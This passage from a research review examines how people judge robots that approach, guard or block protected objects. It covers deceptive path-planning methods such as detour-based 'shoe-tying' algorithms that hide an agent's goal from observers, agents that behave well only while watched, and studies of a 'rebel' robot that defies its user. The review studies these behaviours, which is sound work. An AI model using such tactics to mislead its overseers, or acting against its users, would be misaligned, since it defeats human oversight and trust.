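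Rani and colleagues plan to test their strategies on physical robots, which could change the results in either direction. Lebrun and colleagues cite a review of 12 studies that compared robots in the room with robots on a screen. Of the 39 effects it counted, 79% favoured the robot in the room, for example because people saw it more positively. These findings don't show how people feel when a robot they have been told to watch approaches something they are guarding. Testing in person would also address a newer problem with online studies. Rani and colleagues used attention checks to make sure that their online participants were concentrating, but Lebrun and colleagues warn that such checks are no longer sufficient, because a language model can fill in the questionnaire.

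## What kinds of behaviour near a protected object make people suspicious?

People may have stopped the committing robot because it drove up to the valuables. If so, its designer needs to know how closely and in what way a robot can approach before someone raises the alarm. Masters and colleagues measured this by showing people agents that might have bad intentions and recording when each viewer became suspicious. None of the agents was protecting anything, so the results apply to counter-planning only by inference.

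### Loitering, obfuscation and deception

In this account, suspicion requires a risk that something bad will happen and uncertainty about what the other party intends. Masters and colleagues therefore define suspicious behaviour in relation to a risky goal, one that the observer doesn't want the agent to reach. They also use the radius of maximum probability, inside which a goal is the likeliest one. For a goal g, a lower bound on the radius is the smallest value, over all the other possible goals g′, of

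(cost(g, g′) + cost(s₀, g) − cost(s₀, g′)) / 2

where s₀ is the agent's starting point. For the safe and the cleaning cupboard, 12 steps apart, the radius was 6 because the robot started equally far from both. If it sets out 14 steps from the safe and 10 from the cupboard, the radius grows to (12 + 14 − 10) / 2 = 8. If it sets out 10 steps from the safe and 14 from the cupboard, the radius shrinks to 4.

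*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) derives the formula for the radius from the point where an agent has come closer to both goals by the same amount. A robot that started 14 steps from the safe and 10 from the cupboard reaches this point when it is 8 steps from the safe and 4 from the cupboard, 6 steps closer to each. The goal-probability formula then gives both goals the same probability, and one more step towards the safe makes the safe more probable. The radius is even smaller when a harmless goal is right beside the safe. If a charging point is 4 steps from the safe and both are the same distance from the start, the radius is only 2 steps.

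Loitering is aimless behaviour at about this distance from a risky goal. Behaviour is aimless if the agent pauses or revisits a state. In the experiment, the loitering agent went straight to the radius, moved randomly there for a fixed number of steps, and then went to the risky goal.

Obfuscation keeps the risky goal about as probable to an observer as some other goal. For example, a robot might drive along the line midway between the safe and the cupboard until it has to turn towards one of them.

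Deception makes some other goal look at least as likely as the real one. The researchers produced it with a "shoe-tying" algorithm, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while tailing a suspect. The agent works out the best route to its real goal and follows the first half. Then it picks a random place that isn't one of the possible goals and goes directly there, as if it had business there. It repeats both steps until it is within the radius, then heads straight for the real goal. The published procedure checks the distance only after a detour, so the number of detours depends on chance.

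Researchers disagree about whether ambiguity is a form of deception. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) argue that it isn't, because an observer who believes the real goal is one of several possibilities is correct. The caretaker would still have to decide what to do about a robot that might be heading for the safe.

### What people flagged, and when

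Masters and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific and showed each 15 films, five in each of three settings. In a warehouse, robots pushed boxes into storage areas or out through a doorway. In a hospital, robots drove to charging points or to MRI scanners, which they were not supposed to touch. In the delivery setting, trucks and planes carried three kinds of chemical that could be made into explosives if all three arrived at the same place. The five films in each setting showed the three generated behaviours and two direct routes, one to a safe goal and one to a dangerous one. Of the 450 viewings, 430 produced valid data.

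Participants could flag an agent as suspicious, stop it or declare it safe. The last three columns are averages over the films in which people pressed the buttons concerned:

| Behaviour | Pressed "Suspicious" | Pressed "Stop" | Pressed "Safe" | Steps before flagging | Actions between flagging and stopping | Steps from nearest dangerous goal when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 52.9% | 13.6 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
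| Direct to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 6% | 16.2 | 2.5 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 9.2% | 22.3 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% | 23.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 79.1% | 11.6% | 30.2 | 4.4 | 11.6 |

Whether people flagged an agent depended much more on where it was going than on how it behaved on the way. They flagged 23% of the agents going straight to a safe goal and between 85% and 92% of those going to a dangerous one. The paper's abstract describes the generated behaviours as significantly more suspicious than the baselines, but people flagged the direct route to a dangerous goal most often. This is partly because participants who were certain that an agent was dangerous had to press "Suspicious" before they could stop it, so the button recorded certainty as well as doubt.

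The agent's manner did affect when people became suspicious. People flagged the deceptive agent after 30.2 steps on average, compared with 16.2 for one taking the direct dangerous route. Some of that delay is expected because detours lengthen a journey, but the deceptive and obfuscating agents also got about three steps closer to a dangerous goal before anyone flagged them. Individual distances varied widely, though the difference was significant when the researchers combined the two behaviours. They also report that the effect on timing remained after they allowed for plan length. Elsewhere the paper gives p = .687 for what seems to be the same effect, but this must be a misprint, since the F value beside it (7.67) corresponds to a p-value far below .001.

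People stayed suspicious of loiterers the longest. On average, they waited 8.2 actions between flagging a loiterer and stopping it, compared with 2.5 to 4.4 for the other agents heading for a dangerous goal. Masters and colleagues conclude that loitering is the most suspicious of the behaviours. The longer wait may, however, reflect how much time people had to decide rather than how strongly they suspected the agent. Someone watching a robot drive straight at a scanner has to decide quickly, but can wait if the robot is wandering about some distance away. People did not become less wary while they waited, since they eventually stopped 82% of the loiterers.

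Participants flagged 20 of the 87 agents that were going straight to a safe goal. They stopped 11 of those 20, on average less than one action after flagging them, which left the agents little time to show they were harmless. These false alarms were much more common in the delivery setting, where people in early tests had found the agents' actions hard to interpret.

### The effect of a warning

These participants had good reason to be suspicious. In the warehouse and the hospital, they read in the instructions that the robots knew someone was watching and that some might have been manipulated into theft or sabotage. Twelve of the 15 films each person watched also showed an agent heading for a dangerous goal, so someone who flagged every agent would have been right 80% of the time. People who had no warning and mostly saw harmless robots would probably have flagged fewer.

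An earlier experiment, in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), suggests that a warning can make even honest behaviour look deceptive. The researchers told 69 people that an agent might try to hide its destination and asked them to guess it from part of the route. Early in the route, participants thought a wrong destination more likely than the right one even when the agent was taking the best route, which the paper suggests was because they expected a trick. But after a quarter of the route their guesses were close to random, and random guessing would give the same result because the measure compares the true destination with whichever false one gets the most support. The experiment also had no unwarned group for comparison.

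The results might also differ with trained observers. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, found that trained security camera operators agreed more closely than untrained people about what looked suspicious in real footage. However, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The review *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* describes research in which both law enforcement officers and untrained observers were poor at judging who was concealing something, and no small set of movements reliably revealed it.

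### Why a smooth approach can mislead

An agent can hide its destination without wandering or doubling back, though people tend to imagine it doing both. Masters and Sardina distinguish showing the false, such as heading for a decoy first, from hiding the real, such as taking a route that fits several destinations. They tested both on 50 route-finding problems with several possible destinations. The shortest route averaged 216 units, and going by way of a decoy averaged 375. A planner that avoided any place where the real goal was the most probable one averaged 249, about 15% more than the shortest route, and kept its destination hidden at every point tested up to the radius.

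Honest agents can also mislead by accident. Halfway to the radius, 40% of the shortest routes made some other destination look at least as likely as the real one. The observer in these tests was a program that treated every agent as broadly efficient and did not account for deception.

Human observers can also be misled, and may be confident in the wrong answer. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) tested three strategies for misleading people about a robot's goal: exaggerating a movement towards a decoy, switching back and forth between goals, and keeping the goals equally likely. Exaggeration misled people most. When the robot moved straight down the middle between two objects, many participants were unsure which it wanted, but a surprising number were very confident that it was heading for one of them.

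Participants also found innocent explanations for odd movements. In another of the experiments, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles a robot arm would grab. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds and then made a feint. Seven people thought the feint was intentional. Of the other five, three decided the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. Overall, trust in the robot fell after the feint, even though the rules allowed feints. The fall seemed larger among those who thought the feint was deliberate, but the groups were too small to be sure.

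Stage magic suggests why an alert observer might still miss something. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) points out that magicians reliably mislead audiences who expect to be misled. One way they do this is with a ruse, a plausible but false reason for an action. In the bullet-catch trick, the magician handles a cardboard sleeve, a pot of pens, a wine glass and a plate. Each object has an obvious use at the time, and the audience forgets it once that use is over. Magicians also use repetition. If a magician throws a ball up and catches it twice, then only pretends to throw it, most people report seeing it leave the hand a third time. A caretaker who has often seen a robot mop past the safe might similarly pay little attention the next time it goes that way.

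Masters, Smith and Kirley built these weaknesses into a model of an observer who notices one event at a time and gradually forgets earlier ones. If this observer can't remember where an agent started, it measures progress from the earliest position it does remember. Two caretakers with the same view of a robot could therefore set different radii around the safe if one of them looked up later than the other. The researchers had not tested the model in a formal experiment with people.

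Deceptive movement works less well on someone who has seen it before. In a six-round experiment by Dragan and colleagues, an exaggerated movement towards a decoy misled every participant at first but far fewer by the last round. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* that existing deceptive route planners also fail once a software observer learns from earlier journeys.

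### When the agent is there to protect

A counter-planner often has to go near the thing it is protecting, and until it acts, its route may be the same as a thief's. In Masters and colleagues' study, participants flagged agents taking the direct route to a dangerous goal when the agents were, on average, almost 15 steps away from it. Those who stopped the agents usually did so two or three actions later. If they reacted the same way to a robot on its way to lock the scanner room, many would stop it before it got there. People may be more patient when the warning is vaguer. In Rani and colleagues' study, participants knew only that the robot's owner and purpose were unknown, and just 27% stopped the committing robot.

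The definition of loitering covers anyone who stands still or paces at about the right distance from a safe, whatever the reason, so it includes a guard as well as a thief waiting for a chance. If people treat a waiting guard as they treated the loiterers in the films, they will watch it for some time and probably stop it in the end. That delay could give a robot hovering near an open door several moves in which to close it, though nobody has tested whether closing the door would reassure an observer.

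Planning ahead can also make a protective agent look as if it is hiding something. The patrol car that sets off for the middle of town is heading for a centroid, a position convenient for reaching several goals. Price and colleagues instead use centroids to help an agent conceal its goal, because being at one doesn't reveal which goal the agent wants. A bystander might therefore see a car preparing to block a fugitive make the same opening moves as one concealing its destination.

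Giving the protective robot an ordinary job close to the door may be better than sending it by a roundabout route. Detours delayed suspicion in the experiment, but people still flagged 88% of the deceptive agents, and a feint reduced trust in Dragan and colleagues' bottle game. If the caretaker knows about the job, it counts as another possible goal, so the robot can get closer to the safe before the safe looks like its most likely goal. The job has to be real, because pretending to have work there would be a form of deception, like a magician's ruse.

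A robot that hides its protective plan from a thief can also confuse the caretaker. Yammanuru and colleagues' planner for mixed audiences sometimes keeps the robot in a hostile observer's view to mislead that observer. If the caretaker is watching the same stretch of corridor, they also see only the misleading movement.

A protective act may also look suspicious because it is unusual. In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka distinguish recognising behaviour already known to be suspect, such as leaving a suitcase in a crowd, from recognising anomalies. Few people have seen a cleaning robot lock itself out of a room, so a caretaker could find this alarming without suspecting any particular crime.

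In Masters and colleagues' films, every harmless agent went straight to a harmless destination, so the experiment can't separate how people react to an agent being near something dangerous from how they react to it going there to do damage. Films of a robot that drives just as close to the dangerous object for a harmless purpose, whether or not it locks the door, would start to separate the two reactions.

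## How do people judge an agent that blocks someone else, or blocks them?

If the robot reaches the door before anyone stops it and shuts it in front of someone, the caretaker may judge it differently depending on whether that person is a stranger or the caretaker. The evidence on blocking strangers comes from games in which people pay to act against someone, and from a few studies of robots as guards or peacekeepers. The evidence on blocking the observer comes from studies of robots that defied their users or left an agreed route. None of these agents computed a counter-plan, so applying the results to an agent that does takes some inference.

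### Paying to punish a stranger

In third-party punishment, someone who wasn't harmed pays to penalise a person who treated somebody else badly. Unlike a counter-plan, the punishment comes after the offence, so it can't prevent the harm. But in both cases a bystander is judging much the same thing, which is what sort of agent goes out of its way to act against another.

Often a trustworthy one, according to Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*. Their model has two kinds of people, trustworthy and exploitative, and punishing costs each person either a little or a lot. Trustworthy people more often find it cheap, for example because they have more partners to protect them against retaliation. Someone choosing a partner should therefore accept a person who punishes if

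P(cheap | trustworthy) / P(cheap | exploitative) > c / b

Here b is the probability that a person is trustworthy times what the chooser gains from a trustworthy partner, and c is the probability that the person is exploitative times what the chooser loses to an exploitative one. Suppose half of all people are exploitative, a trustworthy partner is worth 1 and an exploitative one −2, so that c/b = 2. If 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones lose little by punishing, the ratio on the left is 4. A partner who punishes is then worth 0.4 on average, and one who doesn't is worth −0.8.

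The researchers tested the model with about 1,200 pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. One member of each pair, the signaller, first played a game with strangers. In it, a helper could share money with a recipient, and an unaffected punisher could pay to penalise a helper who kept everything. Depending on the condition, the signaller played as punisher, as helper, or once as each. The other member of the pair, the chooser, then decided how much of a sum of money to send to the signaller, depending on what the signaller had done. The experimenters tripled whatever the chooser sent, and the signaller decided how much to give back. The last two columns compare signallers who took the action with those who didn't, in percentage points:

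| What the signaller could do | Action | Share who did it | Extra sent to them | Extra they returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only | Punish | 41% | 16 | 8 |
| Punish or help | Punish | 30% | 4 | −0.3 |
| Punish or help | Help | 82% | 37 | 22 |
| Help only | Help | 81% | 39 | 25 |

Choosers trusted punishers more when punishing was the only available signal, and punishers did return more. When the signaller could also have helped, choosers trusted punishers only slightly more, and punishing no longer predicted how much the signaller would return.

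Choosers seem to have sent more to punishers mainly because they took punishment as evidence of fairness, rather than out of fear. A second experiment compared the trust game with an ultimatum game, in which the signaller could reject a low offer, so choosers had reason to be generous to someone vengeful. Choosers sent punishers 16 points more in the trust game but only 3 points more in the ultimatum game.

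A robot that shuts out a thief may not get the same credit as the punisher in the game. There, everyone knew the helper had been selfish. A counter-planner acts on a prediction, so the caretaker has to believe the visitor was going to steal before the block can count in the robot's favour. The punisher also gave up money, whereas a robot gives up almost nothing by shutting a door. The caretaker can still learn something about the robot from the block, but only because a thieving robot would have had a reason to leave the door open.

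On the other hand, stopping a theft protects the owner, which punishing the thief afterwards does not. If the caretaker sees the block as help, the gain in trust might be closer to the 37 points in the table than to the 4. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, by Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021), reports 24 studies with 21,296 people in which observers preferred partners who compensated victims to partners who punished offenders. Even observers who were inclined to punish had this preference. A robot that shows a confused visitor to the front desk may therefore earn more trust than one that locks the visitor out, even if the valuables are equally safe.

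### Language models as participants

Researchers can now run such a game without human participants. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had copies of the language model GPT-4o play the signallers and choosers. In their version, the selfish helper had $10, and a punisher could pay $2 to take away $6 of it.

The simplest agents all punished, every time. The researchers then gave each agent a persona with its own background and personality, which produced a mixture of punishers and non-punishers, but choosers still treated the two alike. The choosers began to favour punishers only when a further prompt told them to consider what kind of person their partner was. These are average percentages, with standard deviations in brackets:

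| | People | Agents with personas and the prompt about partners | Agents with personas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9 (37.4) | 50.0 (12.8) | 48.5 (17.1) |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5 (38.2) | 41.0 (15.7) | 48.0 (18.8) |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3 (22.5) | 55.0 (8.9) | 59.0 (12.2) |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9 (26.0) | 45.0 (10.8) | 48.9 (13.0) |

The agents with both additions showed the same two effects as people, though the trust bonus for punishers was 9 points instead of 16. This supports the human finding less than it may appear to, because the researchers knew the result they were aiming for and added components until the agents produced it. The prompt that made the difference is close to an instruction for the chooser to interpret punishment as a sign of character. GPT-4o may also have learned the finding from its training data, since the original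 paper had been public for years.

The agents also resembled each other far more than people do. Human choosers varied more than twice as much in what they sent, and 65% of the agents punished, compared with 41% of people. The agents' narrower range would be a serious drawback in a study of stop buttons, which needs to measure how many of the most wary people will press. In a second simulation, about gossip and exclusion from groups, the same kind of agent reproduced only three of six human effects until the researchers added a prompt about long-term earnings. An agent that imitates people well in one situation may therefore imitate them badly in another.

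A simulation is better suited to suggesting what to test. When Cross and colleagues told the signallers that nobody would learn of their choice, the share who punished fell from 65% to 49%, a precise prediction that others can check with people. Researchers could likewise show the films of the door and the distant switch to simulated caretakers before paying for human viewers. But the agents in this study were judging other simulated people, so even a perfect match with the human data would not show whether people give a robot the credit they give a person.

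### When the blocker is a robot

In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people a two-minute film of a robot guarding a checkpoint. The robot checks two men's badges and lets them in. It refuses a third man, who looks confused and comes closer to scan his badge again. After a final warning, the robot drives him off with a high-intensity strobe light. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

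On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated the robot's ability at about 4.5, its integrity at about 4.1 and its benevolence at about 2.8. (These figures combine the separate averages for men and women. Women rated ability and benevolence somewhat higher.) Unlike the caretaker, the viewers had read exactly what the robot was for, so knowing an agent's goal and seeing the agent carry it out may not be enough to make it seem kind. But the low benevolence score could be a reaction to the weapon rather than to the refusal, because the study had no film in which the robot let everyone through or refused the man without using the light.

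The viewers' desire to use such a robot also depended on the setting. On a five-point scale, they rated it at 3.5 for a military installation, 2.4 for a hospital and 2.0 for their own home. A robot that blocks people may be more acceptable where they already expect a guard.

People may also think a robot has less right than a person to step in. Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran two online studies (80 and 100 participants) on whether delivery robots should intervene when they witness violence in the street. Participants often thought a robot would be more effective than a human but still agreed more with a human intervening, so their reservations can't have been mainly about ability. One of the strategies they preferred was filming, which doesn't block the attacker.

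### A tool that defies its user

A person blocked by a robot knows what they were trying to do and can compare that intention with the robot's behaviour, whereas a bystander has to guess at both. In principle, this should help the blocked person tell a robot that opposes them from one that has misunderstood.

*Rebellion and Obedience* (Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas, 2019) describes a robot that could either obey its user or rebel. It was a handheld tool with a motorised tip and an eye tracker. Users held it up to a television screen and copied a pattern by picking up and placing virtual blocks. The software used the previous four seconds of eye movements to predict which block the user would pick up next and where it would go. It was right about 72% of the time half a second before a pick, and 80% of the time a second and a half before a block was placed. Guessing would have been right at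 most 25% of the time in both tests.

The researchers then used the predictions to steer the tip. In one mode, the robot moved towards the target the user seemed to want. In "rebel" mode, it moved towards the target the user seemed to want least, and in a third mode it chose a target at random. The analysis covered eighteen people, who each tried all three modes in random order. They knew only that the robot would move and try to help. After each trial, they filled in a standard workload questionnaire that includes a frustration rating.

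People were significantly more frustrated with the rebel robot than with the obedient one (p = .019 in the paper's table, though its text gives 0.19). Frustration with the random robot did not differ significantly from frustration with the obedient robot (p = .469) or the rebel (p = .495). The robot's behaviour had no significant effect on overall workload or on the number of blocks people placed per minute.

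The researchers took users' frustration as a sign that the software had correctly predicted which target they wanted. They couldn't ask users whether a prediction was correct once the robot was moving, because users might change their minds to suit the robot. If the predictions had been worthless, a robot that avoided the predicted target should have annoyed people no more than one that approached it.

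The users had no such comparison to judge by, and nothing in the results suggests that they saw the defiance as a sign of understanding. If they had, the rebel might have frustrated them more than the random robot. One person remarked, "Now the robot does its own thing, I don't like it", which would fit either robot. Others began to follow the robot's lead, and one found the task easier because they didn't have to think much.

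A rebel robot looks at first like one that doesn't understand the user. A robot that picks at random from four blocks misses the one the user wants three times in four. If the rebel always misses it, ten misses in a row are only (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, times more likely from the rebel than from the random robot. An attentive user could have told them apart, since each trial involved 19 blocks, but these users were trying to finish quickly. A caretaker who has seen one door close has far less evidence, and could easily mistake deliberate obstruction for a malfunction.

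The tool that resisted its users also did so only mildly, since they could push it back towards their own target. The questionnaire measured frustration, not trust, but *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, a study of a robot adviser, suggests the two are linked. Participants' ratings of their own psychological reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose, strongly predicted their beliefs about whether to trust the robot. A locked door restricts a person's freedom more than a tool they can push back, so it might also lower trust more.

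For *What Happens When Robots Punish*, Jois and Wagner built a robotic exoskeleton that physically restrained people who sorted coloured chips inaccurately or too slowly. A counter-plan can stop someone who has not yet done anything, which seems harder to accept without an explanation than being restrained after a mistake.

### Leaving the agreed route

An explanation made a large difference in a virtual military mission described in *The Journey or the Destination*, by Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024). The 82 participants, mostly students, each followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies at a set time. In training, the robot led them over a bridge, and they learned that keeping to the plan was crucial. In the mission, the robot turned off the route because the river had dried up. The participants could not see the river at that point.

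For half of the participants, a computer voice gave regular updates and explained that a dry river had made a faster route possible. For the rest, the robot changed course silently. Depending on the version, the team either crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early or met quicksand and failed. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points in the mission.

The robot's ratings held steady through the detour when it explained itself and fell when it didn't, leaving the two groups 1.2 points apart directly afterwards. The difference shrank to 1.0 before the outcome and 0.8 after it, but remained significant. At the end, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. Success raised the ratings whether or not the robot had explained itself, and an explanation didn't reduce the effect of failure.

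The importance of the outcome puts a counter-planner at a disadvantage. Kox and colleagues' participants found out whether the detour had worked. But when a robot keeps a caretaker out of a room to prevent an accident, and no accident happens, the caretaker can't tell whether the robot was right or there was never any danger. The caretaker is inconvenienced without seeing any benefit. An explanation may therefore matter more, and it is more convincing if the caretaker can check it, for instance by looking at a gas meter outside the door.

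The explanation helped with doubts about competence more than with doubts about motive. The silent detour lowered ratings of the robot's ability and integrity but hardly changed ratings of its benevolence, which never differed significantly between the explained and silent groups. Kox and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the mission was about how well the robot did its job. The robot and the participant shared a goal throughout, and participants had no reason to doubt that. So the result doesn't test the view of Rani and colleagues that explanations do little for someone who doubts a robot's intentions.

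The group whose mission would succeed rated its robot as more benevolent, but it had already done so before the detour, when the two groups' experiences had not yet differed, so at least part of the difference must be chance. The explained and silent versions also differed in voice as well as explanation, because only one of the robots spoke. The researchers think the voice alone can't account for the result, since routine updates made no difference in training. Participants also had to stay with the robot wherever it went. The researchers suggest that a robot should ask permission before departing from a plan, or that its users should settle in advance when it may act on its own.

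### Plans for a partner's failure

Some philosophers would say that a plan against somebody can damage trust even if nobody carries it out. *Trust and Contingency Plans* (Chae, 2023) examines plans of the form "if you breach our trust, I will do this" and distinguishes two types.

A paternalistic plan uses a threat to keep the other person to their word. For example, Andy, who is always late, promises his friend Abby that he will be on time for dinner at a nice restaurant. She replies with a smile that he will pay for dinner if he is late. Andy is hurt, and Chae thinks he has reason to be, because Abby is treating him as something to be managed rather than as a person who has decided to keep his promise.

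A Plan B protects the planner if the other person fails. Ben and Bianca are engaged and have agreed that marriage requires fidelity. Bianca then presents him with a contract under which he would owe her $1 million in a divorce if he were unfaithful. She has begun planning for a future in which she does well apart from him, partly at his expense. In Chae's view, either fault is enough to undermine the trust the planner hopes for, even if Andy turns up on time and Ben stays faithful.

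The argument rests on the philosopher Berislav Marušić's account of promises. On this account, a sincere promise answers the question of what the person will do, and trusting the person means accepting that answer. Abby instead treats Andy's promise as one more piece of evidence to weigh against his record of lateness. One could object that she is only giving him an extra reason to be punctual, but Chae replies that she would not need to if she had taken him at his word.

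Chae makes a possible exception for a couple who agree together on how to divide their property if they separate. Neither is threatening the other, and both want the arrangement. Even this might conflict with trust if they have vowed to stay together for life, rather than vowed to try.

The argument also applies to strangers. A woman on a bus idly wonders what she would do if the other passengers were out to get her. She picks out an exit, notices she could use her umbrella as a weapon, and starts to see the next person who stands in front of her as an obstacle. She hasn't done anything to the other passengers, but the plan has changed how she sees them. Chae makes the same criticism of citizens who carry guns in case others attack them.

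Some evidence suggests that people value a lack of calculation in each other. In two experiments reported in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found that people who cooperated without first working out the cost both seemed and were more trustworthy. People were also more likely to cooperate this way when others could see how they decided. A counter-planner has to calculate, because it must work out what the other party might do and how to pre-empt it.

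### Whether the argument covers machines

Chae writes only about people. How far the argument applies to machines depends on who is planning against whom.

The caretaker's stop button is a contingency plan against the robot. The button doesn't seem to wrong the robot, which has made no promise and, as far as anyone knows, has no feelings to hurt. It also need not conflict with trust as the experiments use the term. For Chae, trusting people means not treating their promise as a matter of probability, but in Rani and colleagues' formula, trust is a probability, which can be high or low whether or not the caretaker has a button.

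A safeguard reduces how much trust the caretaker needs. In the earlier calculation, the caretaker had to be about 98.5% sure of the robot before leaving it running. If insurance reduced the loss from 1,000 to 10, the condition on trust, T, would become 10T − 10(1 − T) > −5, which holds when T is above 25%. Bianca's contract may spoil her marriage, but the same kind of plan makes it reasonable for the caretaker to use a machine they hardly know.

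Chae's two criticisms also don't apply to preemptive commitment, because a robot that locks itself out is planning for its own breach rather than the caretaker's, and it bears the burden itself.

The argument is strongest when the machine plans against the person. A robot that locks the safe because it predicts that the caretaker will steal treats the caretaker as Abby treats Andy. In one respect it goes further, because Andy could still prove Abby wrong by arriving on time, whereas the caretaker cannot disprove the prediction once the safe is locked.

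Yet people put up with many machines that guard against them. A cash machine may keep a card after several wrong codes, and few customers take it as a comment on their character. This may be because they know the rule before they put the card in, and benefit from it when a thief has their card. That makes the arrangement more like the couple's agreement about property than like Bianca's demand. Knowing the rule beforehand also fits Kox and colleagues' advice to settle in advance when a robot may act on its own. The machine also treats everybody alike, but that can't be the whole explanation for Chae, because someone who carries a gun in case of attack is also guarding against everybody and, in Chae's view, still weakens trust between citizens.

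By this reasoning, a robot that locks the safe at six every evening should offend nobody, but one that locks it because a particular person has just walked in might offend a great deal. An employee who finds that a machine has singled them out is likely to ask who programmed it to do so, and could lose more trust in their employer than in the machine.

An experiment could test this by keeping the lock the same and changing only the reason for it. One group would learn that the safe locks at a fixed time. A second would learn that the robot locked it because it predicted they would take something. A third would agree beforehand to let the robot decide when to lock it. If Chae's argument extends to machines, the second group should rate the robot lowest for benevolence. If people expect machines to have safeguards, all three groups should give similar ratings.

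## Can a signal of good intent be faked or misread?

A thief has more to gain than a cleaner from looking harmless, so it has reason to copy any behaviour that reassures a caretaker. Economists study this problem as a signalling game. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, such as whether the sender means to steal. The receiver sees what the sender does and decides how to respond. Rani and colleagues mention a job applicant whose education shows an employer what the applicant can do. The harder it would be for a weak applicant to get a degree, the more the employer can rely on it.

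### The price of looking harmless

An observer can use a signal to tell harmless agents from harmful ones if a harmful agent would lose more by sending it than it would gain from the observer's trust, and a harmless agent would gain more from that trust than it would lose.

Suppose a caretaker leaves a robot running only if it gives the signal. Staying on is worth 10 to a cleaner, which can finish the floor, and 100 to a thief, which can take the valuables. Either robot loses 2 whether it locks the door for good or walks away from it. A thief that walks away loses another 2 by coming back.

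| Signal | Cost to a cleaner | Cleaner ends up with | Cost to a thief | Thief ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door for good | 2 | 8 | 2 + 100 = 102 | −2 |
| Walk away from the door | 2 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 96 |

A robot that gives no signal ends up with 0. A thief would end up with less than that if it locked the door, so it won't, and the caretaker can conclude that a robot that does is a cleaner. Both cleaners and thieves do better by walking away than by giving no signal, so walking away doesn't help the caretaker tell them apart. Locking the door is an effective signal even though a cleaner loses very little by doing it, because a thief would lose 102, nearly all of it from the theft it could no longer commit.

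The calculation changes if the thief also wants something else. Suppose the building has a medicine cabinet worth 150 to the thief. The caretaker's trust is then worth 250, and the thief still loses 102 by locking the door, so the thief locks it, robs the cabinet and comes out 148 ahead. The valuables are safe, but a caretaker who treated the locked door as proof of good character has lost the medicine.

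An honest robot may also have too much to lose by sending the signal. If nine-tenths of the dirt is in the room with the valuables, a cleaning robot that locks itself out of that room loses 9 of its 10 points, plus another 2 for locking itself out. It will therefore leave the door open, and the caretaker would be wrong to judge it badly for that.

Rani and colleagues cite a concern that AI may weaken many signals by making them easier to produce. A lock should be fairly safe from this, since what deters a thief from locking it is losing the chance to steal, not the effort of turning the key. Written assurances of good intent were already easy to produce before AI.

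### Is walking away worth anything?

By this reasoning, caretakers should prefer the lock, but the 30 participants in the 2026 study gave better ratings to the robot that kept its distance. In the theory, the receiver considers what a clever thief would do. The experiment gave people little reason to do this, because none of them saw a robot walk away and then come back to steal.

The mathematics behind the two strategies does not account for pretence either. Rani and colleagues' imaginary thief gains nothing from the caretaker's trust, so it never acts honest to win it. The earlier estimate that taking five steps away from the safe could raise trust from 75% to 98.7% depends on this assumption. A real thief could run the same avoidance program as an honest robot until the caretaker left.

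Walking away can signal good intent because the robot has to keep doing it, and a thief would pass up a chance to steal each time. If the valuables go to the bank at five o'clock, a robot that has stayed away until five has given up the theft as completely as one that locked the door. Waiting is also risky for a thief who might be found out at any moment.

How much the caretaker can learn by watching the robot depends on how many thieves can wait. Suppose a quarter of robots are thieves. Half of the thieves are impatient and steal on 30% of their visits, while the other half wait until nobody is watching. After ten harmless visits, the caretaker's confidence that the robot is a cleaner rises from 75% to 85.4%. More harmless visits can never raise it above 85.7%, because patient thieves act exactly like cleaners while they are watched. The caretaker in the earlier example needed to be about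 98.5% confident before leaving the robot running, which would be possible only if fewer than about 4.5% of thieves were patient.

A signal that some thieves fake can still be worth acting on. An economic theory called Bayesian persuasion is used to calculate how much falsehood such a signal can carry. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) applies the theory to self-driving cars and explains it with a standard example. A judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor commits in advance to an investigation that reports every guilty defendant as guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent. The innocent defendants reported as guilty make up 30% of all defendants (70% × 3/7), the same share as the guilty, so a report of guilt is right half the time. The judge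 therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing how the investigation works. The caretaker's 4.5% comes from the same kind of calculation with a much stricter standard of proof.

Peng and colleagues add a number for how far a person believes the signal itself:

Belief afterwards = (1 − θ) · belief before + θ · belief after a full update

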